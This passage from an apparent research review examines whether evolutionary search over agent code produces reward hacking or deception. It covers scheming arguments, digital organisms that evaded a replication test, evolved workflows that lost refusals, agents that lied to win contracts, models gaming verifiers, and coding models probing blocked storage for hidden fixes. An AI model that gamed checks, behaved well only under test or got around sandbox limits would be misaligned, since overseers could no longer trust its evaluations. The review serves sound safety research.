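EvalAlloc, the sparse testing method from Luo and colleagues, needs about half as many evaluation cells as full testing, counting those for its final knockout. It first tests all valid candidates on 30 tasks. The best 30 continue to 60 tasks, the best 15 to 120 and the best eight to all 300. The method reuses earlier results, so it never tests a candidate on the same task twice.

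The search tests candidates mostly on the same tasks because this makes comparisons less noisy. If two agents take different tasks, one may score lower only because its tasks were harder. If they take the same tasks, a hard one usually lowers both scores and has little effect on the difference between them. For two agents *a* and *b* tested on *k* shared tasks, the variance of that difference is

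(σ*a*² + σ*b*² − 2σ*ab*) / *k*,

where σ*a*² and σ*b*² measure how much each agent's results vary from task to task, and the covariance σ*ab* measures how far they succeed and fail on the same tasks. With separate random tasks, the covariance term disappears and the variance is larger.

Suppose one agent solves 60 percent of all tasks, another solves 55 percent, and 50 percent are solved by both. The variances of their per-task scores are 0.24 and 0.2475, and the covariance is 0.50 − 0.60 × 0.55 = 0.17. If both agents run on the same 60 tasks, the standard error of the difference in their solve rates is √((0.24 + 0.2475 − 2 × 0.17)/60), or about 5 percentage points. If each agent runs on a separate set of 60 tasks, it is √((0.24 + 0.2475)/60), or about 9 points. Each agent would need about 200 separate tasks to match the precision of 60 shared ones.

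Luo and colleagues tested this on records of 24 complete searches. They checked how often scores on 60 tasks would correctly rank two candidates whose scores on all 300 tasks differed by at most 3 points.

| Tasks used | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Informative tasks, shared | 73.2% |
| Informative tasks, different for each candidate | 67.4% |
| Random tasks, shared | 64.9% |
| Random tasks, different for each candidate | 62.6% |

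Informative tasks are those that some candidates solve and others don't. The method for unshared tasks drew its tasks from a larger pool of 120, so they were probably less informative on average. This may explain part of the 5.8-point gap. The rows with random tasks better isolate the effect of sharing, which added only 2.3 points there. All four methods also used a statistical model that adjusts for task difficulty, which may already have removed some of the noise.

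The knockout has clearer support. Removing it lowered the average score on new tasks from 0.708 to 0.691 in the same ShinkaEvolve searches, with a drop on all four benchmarks. Using the knockout increased the share of candidate-task pairs tested from 27 to 44 percent.

This method corrects noise, not loopholes, so candidate F would keep its false advantage in every round.

### Reading the lineage

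A reviewer can notice a problem that nobody thought to test for, as Poudel and colleagues did with the programs that kept the whole cache. They can also read a lineage to find which edit introduced a trick, and the winning lineages in EvoTrace were short enough to read in full.

The programs are often short enough to read. They averaged 262 lines with OpenEvolve and 458 with ShinkaEvolve in the study by Cheng and colleagues, who report that they readily understood the solutions in all ten case studies. AlphaEvolve's mathematical search programs are harder to interpret, but Georgiev and colleagues could still study the constructions they produced. Neither team reports how many hours the reading took or how many exploits it missed. Reading only the highest-scoring programs could also waste effort because many may repeat the same exploit, as 69 did in transaction scheduling.

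### Which safeguards have controlled tests?

Controlled comparisons mostly concern noise and overfitting. Luo and colleagues compared EvalAlloc with full testing, using three runs per setting, and Cheng and colleagues varied the detail of the feedback. Hambardzumyan and colleagues replaced self-reported scores with fixed, hidden data. Their comparison also covered possible gaming but could not distinguish it from luck.

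To test a safeguard against loopholes, Ishibashi and colleagues ran the same search with and without a second agent's review, but only twice per setting. Poudel and colleagues retested their KV-cache programs after repairing them, but don't report rerunning the affected searches with the length check in place. Cheng and colleagues compared small edits with whole-file rewrites but didn't publish counts, and Jin and colleagues didn't test their overrides separately. A stronger test of a safeguard would repeat a search many times with and without it and count the exploits among all candidates, including those that never became the best.

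## Could selection of this kind produce deceptive agents?

Selection has produced simulated organisms that behaved differently when a test was running, even though they had no language model and no goals. None of the code and agent searches described so far is known to have produced an agent that behaved well under evaluation in order to pursue another goal later. Where candidates gamed their scores, the behaviour may have come from the proposer's training rather than from the search.

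### Scheming and what training selects

An AI is scheming if it behaves well under evaluation so that it can pursue a different goal later. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) uses a narrower definition, in which the AI seeks high reward during training to help itself or other AIs gain power. Such an AI has to understand the process that trains it, care about something beyond the current task, and expect good behaviour now to help it achieve its goal later. An agent that fakes a test result just to get the score doesn't meet this definition.

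Carlsmith estimated that standard training would have about a 25 percent chance of producing a schemer if the model were somewhat more capable than humans, coherently pursued goals and understood its own situation. One of his main reasons is the counting argument. Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins. A model that does well without scheming must want the coins, something closely tied to them, or the reward itself. A schemer could want almost anything in the long run, such as paperclips or staples, because any of these goals gives it a reason to do well for now. More possible schemers than non-schemers would therefore do well in training, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

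Carlsmith doubts the last step because it ignores how strongly training selects. People build cars even though most arrangements of car parts are not cars. He imagines 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for each goal that is not schemer-like. If each training step at least halves the remaining possibilities, 100 steps are enough to offset those odds, and a large training run may have more than a million. He concludes only that scheming deserves substantial weight unless there is a good reason why training would avoid it.

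A related argument is that if so many goals lead to scheming, training can arrive at a very simple one, which may take up fewer of the model's parameters and leave more for the task. Carlsmith expects this saving to be small, because any capable model has to represent concepts such as honesty anyway. He guesses that the extra reasoning a schemer must do outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal.

Neither argument directly describes a search over code around a fixed model, because both are about goals that training might store in the weights, and this search changes only prompts and code. If the model was already a schemer, every candidate agent that runs on it may still inherit the problem. The prompts and code come from what the proposer tends to write, which is nothing like an even draw from all possible goals, and a simpler goal in a prompt doesn't free any parameters.

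The selection is also much weaker, since choosing the best of 80 independent candidates amounts to 6.3 bits, compared with 100 in Carlsmith's example. But a scaffold can contain an instruction that works like a goal, or code that detects when it is being tested, so a search could produce deceptive behaviour without changing the model.

### Organisms that stopped replicating during a test

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes a case in which selection alone produced such behaviour. Charles Ofria of Michigan State University was studying populations of digital organisms, small programs that copied themselves and mutated. An organism could replicate faster by performing certain tasks. Ofria wanted to study how organisms evolve to withstand harmful mutations, so he tried to block every mutation that sped up replication.

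After each mutation, his system paused and tested how fast the new organism copied itself in a separate environment. It deleted any mutant that replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates should therefore have stopped improving. They stayed constant at first but later rose.

Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs, so they passed the test. In the normal environment, they replicated faster than their ancestors. The paper compares this to playing dead in front of a predator.

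Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the normal ones. This helped, but replication rates kept rising because the organisms now performed the tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50 percent chance of surviving the test, and could then use the task to replicate faster. Ofria solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage and removing, in real time, any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

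None of these organisms had a goal or understood that it was being tested. Only mutants that happened to replicate slowly in the test survived. The second version is harder to prevent because it doesn't rely on a difference between testing and normal use that could be removed. An agent that misbehaves in a random 5 percent of its runs would have about a 60 percent chance of passing ten realistic tests.

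### When does selection favour deception?

Unlike most agent searches, Ofria's experiment selected organisms in two settings. The test determined which mutants the system deleted, and the normal environment determined which survivors multiplied, so an organism gained by behaving differently in the two. The Darwin Gödel Machine measures agents only on its benchmark, so an agent's behaviour elsewhere doesn't affect its chance of becoming a parent.

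This difference matters for an argument in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The paper argues that agents that are safe during evaluation but unsafe in use will have the highest fitness, because unsafe agents fail the evaluation and safe ones always lose some performance to safety. The argument works if performance in use affects selection, for instance because customer ratings decide which agents the developer keeps. If only the evaluation counts, an agent that is safe during it loses as much performance there as an agent that is always safe, and being unsafe later doesn't raise its fitness. As confirmation, the paper cites an Anthropic finding that reward hacking in one area led to broader misalignment, but that finding comes from reinforcement learning, which changes the weights.

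Zhang and colleagues warn more broadly that if a benchmark leaves out properties such as safety, the Darwin Gödel Machine's loop "could amplify misalignment over successive generations". They also worry that repeated edits could make an agent's code too complex for people to oversee. Misalignment could grow without any deception, because a search can lose a property it doesn't measure.

### Safety loss in self-evolving agents

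*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of loss. The researchers used a search system called AFlow to improve a workflow for writing code around a fixed model, Qwen2.5-72B. The search ran for 20 iterations and scored each workflow on ordinary programming problems. The original workflow refused 36.3 percent of requests to write harmful software, and the evolved one refused 5.6 percent.

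A harmless-looking evolved workflow asked the model for three independent answers and then had it choose one. Shao and colleagues found that this last step could favour a more detailed answer, which for a harmful request might be the more dangerous one. In one case, the model chose code that communicated with an attacker's server over code that only simulated this by printing text.

The structure of the workflow may explain most of the drop. If each answer has a 36.3 percent chance of being a refusal, and the last step picks a refusal only when all three answers are refusals, the agent would refuse 0.363³, or 4.8 percent, of the requests. This is close to the measured 5.6 percent, but it is only a rough check because three answers to the same request are not really independent. Adding a safety reminder to the last step raised the measured rate to 13.1 percent.

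Stored experience had a similar effect. A coding agent on Qwen3-Coder-480B summarized its strategies over three rounds of SWE-bench tasks. With these notes in its prompt, it refused 54.4 percent of harmful requests, down from 99.4 percent. Telling the agent to treat the notes only as references raised the rate to 66.9 percent. In a simulated customer-service job, another agent behaved safely for dozens of rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. Its behaviour on the test requests then suddenly became much less safe.

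Safety declined in these cases without any change to the weights, but this was not deception. The coding agents did not hide anything during the search, because the evaluator never sent them a harmful request. Scoring their responses to such requests would have revealed the problem.

Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, studied a setting where lying did help agents win. Two agents competed for a contract, and a client, played by GPT-4o, chose between them without seeing their true abilities. After each session, an agent could rewrite its own strategy as text. When the rules allowed deception, one revision raised the Qwen3-Max agent's win rate from 12 to 56 percent, and it made false claims more often. The authors describe deception as an evolutionarily stable strategy.

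The experiment shows that an agent can improve its lies without weight updates if lies win contracts. It included only one revision, so it can't show whether a strategy is stable. It also doesn't show that selection made honest agents dishonest, because all six models made false claims in at least 84 percent of single-turn sessions before any revision, even when the instructions did not mention deception. The agents lied to win the current contract rather than to protect a later plan.

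### Reasons to doubt that gaming reveals a hidden goal

An agent can game a score without having a hidden goal. Wahi points out that an optimizer need not represent an evaluator's weakness to exploit it, because keeping high-scoring outputs is enough to make scoring errors that favour them more common. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes a case from classical genetic programming in which GenProg, a system that repairs programs by evolving their code, produced a program that deleted the files holding the correct answers. The evaluator then gave perfect scores to that program and all its competitors. If a language model had written the same edit, many readers would suspect sabotage. The edit that gave agent 114 its perfect score in the hallucination experiment also has innocent explanations.

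Small budgets are another reason to doubt that selection would produce deceptive agents. A scaffold that behaved well only during tests would need code to recognize a test and code to behave differently outside one. Neither part raises the score on its own, so selection wouldn't preserve partial versions, though it can preserve those of an ordinary loophole. The proposer would have to write the whole mechanism at once, or the parts would have to survive by luck. A capable model could write it in one edit, but then the deception would come from the model rather than from selection.

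People can also read what a search produces. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) used GEPA to evolve system prompts for a fixed model, Qwen3-30B, and compared this with training the same model by reinforcement learning. The three tasks they used had scoring rules that rewarded bad behaviour. In one task, the model earned reward for agreeing with a user's delusions, but only if the user's history showed that they trusted AI uncritically.

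The trained model learned to treat the two kinds of users differently, but its written reasoning rarely mentioned why. The evolved prompts often stated the strategy outright. Across the three tasks, a second model could detect frequent hacking more reliably from the prompts than from the trained model's reasoning. Removing the hacking instructions from the prompts reduced the hacking and kept part of the legitimate improvement.

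This comparison favours prompts in two ways. Biddulph and Carroll deliberately chose hacks that a model can carry out without written reasoning, and most of their searches explicitly asked the proposer to look for hacks, though an additional test suggested that the advantage remains without that request. Reading also has limits. The workflow from AFlow looked harmless, but its effect came from how the code interacted with the model, which can't be seen from the code alone.

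### Hacking that comes from the proposer's training

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that AlphaEvolve users said hacks were common. It attributes the hacks' ingenuity to the language model that writes the edits. A separate AI critic caught many familiar loopholes before a search began, but new ones still appeared. If language models learn to exploit evaluators during their own training, they could do the same in any search that uses them.

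Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, tested whether training causes the habit. They studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer. Their puzzles showed trains labelled eastbound or westbound, and the model had to find a general rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". A weak check tested only whether the rule labelled the puzzle's trains correctly, so a model could pass by listing the eastbound trains by name.

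To detect such shortcuts, the team renamed all the trains and cars and tested the same answer again. A general rule still works after the renaming, but an answer that just lists names fails. On 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5 nano took 368 shortcuts and GPT-5 took four. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and three Ministral models took none, and the team believes none of them had this kind of training.

The models differ in many other ways, and for the closed models the team had to guess the training method. Some models with this training also took no shortcuts, including the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, an open model. Olmo 3.1, which had more of the same training, took 13 shortcuts.

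A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence. The team trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model identically, except that the first was rewarded using the weak check and the second using the check with renaming. For about 250 steps, the first model earned similar rewards under both checks. Its rewards then diverged, and after 500 steps the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. The second model's gap stayed near zero. There was only one run per check, but the result shows that a flawed reward can teach a model to take shortcuts.

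Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, looked for the habit in current coding models. Nine models received the same tools, instructions and 20 difficult tasks from Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM, three large open-source projects. Gui blocked internet access and removed all later versions of the code so that the models couldn't get the official fixes. Nearly every model tried to find them anyway. Some searched the project's history, others looked for deleted data in its internal storage, and some scanned the whole disk.

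The models differed widely. MiniMax M3.1 Flash made such attempts on nine of the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks, while Kimi K2.7 Code made only one. Claude Opus 4.8 also had only one flagged case across all 20 tasks. The Kimi and Claude cases occurred on the same task, a build-system repair for which Gui considers searching installed packages ordinary engineering.

Since the scaffold and tasks were the same, the differences must come mainly from the models. Gui concludes that the models learned the shortcut in training environments that leaked the answers. This is plausible, but the study did not examine or vary their training. It also defines cheating so broadly that even listing the installed libraries can count.

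Researchers disagree about how training gives models a tendency to hack objectives. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two accounts, one in which a model inherits the tendency from its initial training and one in which reinforcement learning amplifies it. On either account, the proposer could have this tendency before a search begins.

A search may also pass the habit to a proposer that didn't have it. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained a small coding model until it cheated on its tests. Without changing the weights of other models, they then showed them its successful programs as examples, much as an evolutionary search shows the proposer programs from the archive. After ten examples from other tasks, 84.9 percent of Claude Opus 4.7's programs contained a confirmed hack, compared with 17.4 percent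 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.4 percent for GPT-5.5.

On hard tasks, the hacks could persist when each model learned only from the previous one's programs. In one chain of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, the hacks became more common and the justifications for them became more persuasive. Comments in the code could therefore mislead a reviewer who relies on them, even if no agent has a long-term plan.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

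Researchers could separate the proposer's contribution from that of selection by running the same search, with the same evaluator and budget, using proposers that differ only in their tendency to hack. Comparing a strong commercial model with a weak one would not isolate that tendency, because the two also differ in skill. The two Olmo models that Helff and colleagues trained are much more closely matched.

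The search could evolve rules for the same train puzzles. The weak check would score the rules, and the check with renaming would count shortcuts without influencing the search. Each model would also write the same number of rules with no selection and no earlier rules in its prompt, to show how often it takes shortcuts by default.

If the habit comes from the proposer, the model trained on the weak check should take many shortcuts from the first generation, and the second model should take few even in late generations. If selection matters more, the second model's shortcut rate should climb well above its rate in the independent attempts. Some runs could start with a single shortcut in the archive to test whether the second model copies it.

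The experiment should use several evaluation budgets. If the second model takes a shortcut in one of every 1,000 independent attempts, a run of 100 attempts has about a 10 percent chance of containing a shortcut, while a run of 5,000 almost certainly contains one. The team could therefore conclude that only the proposer matters if it ran only small searches, or that the proposer hardly matters if it ran only large ones. The team would also need to train each model several times and check that both solve the puzzles equally well.

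This design measures hacking rather than deception. A test for deception would need two environments, as in Ofria's case. The search would reject any agent that broke a rule in a recognizable test, but would score the remaining agents on other tasks where breaking the rule raised the score. Researchers could then count the agents that followed the rule only during the test. A control version, in which breaking the rule did not raise the score, would show how often the proposer writes such agents without selection for them.
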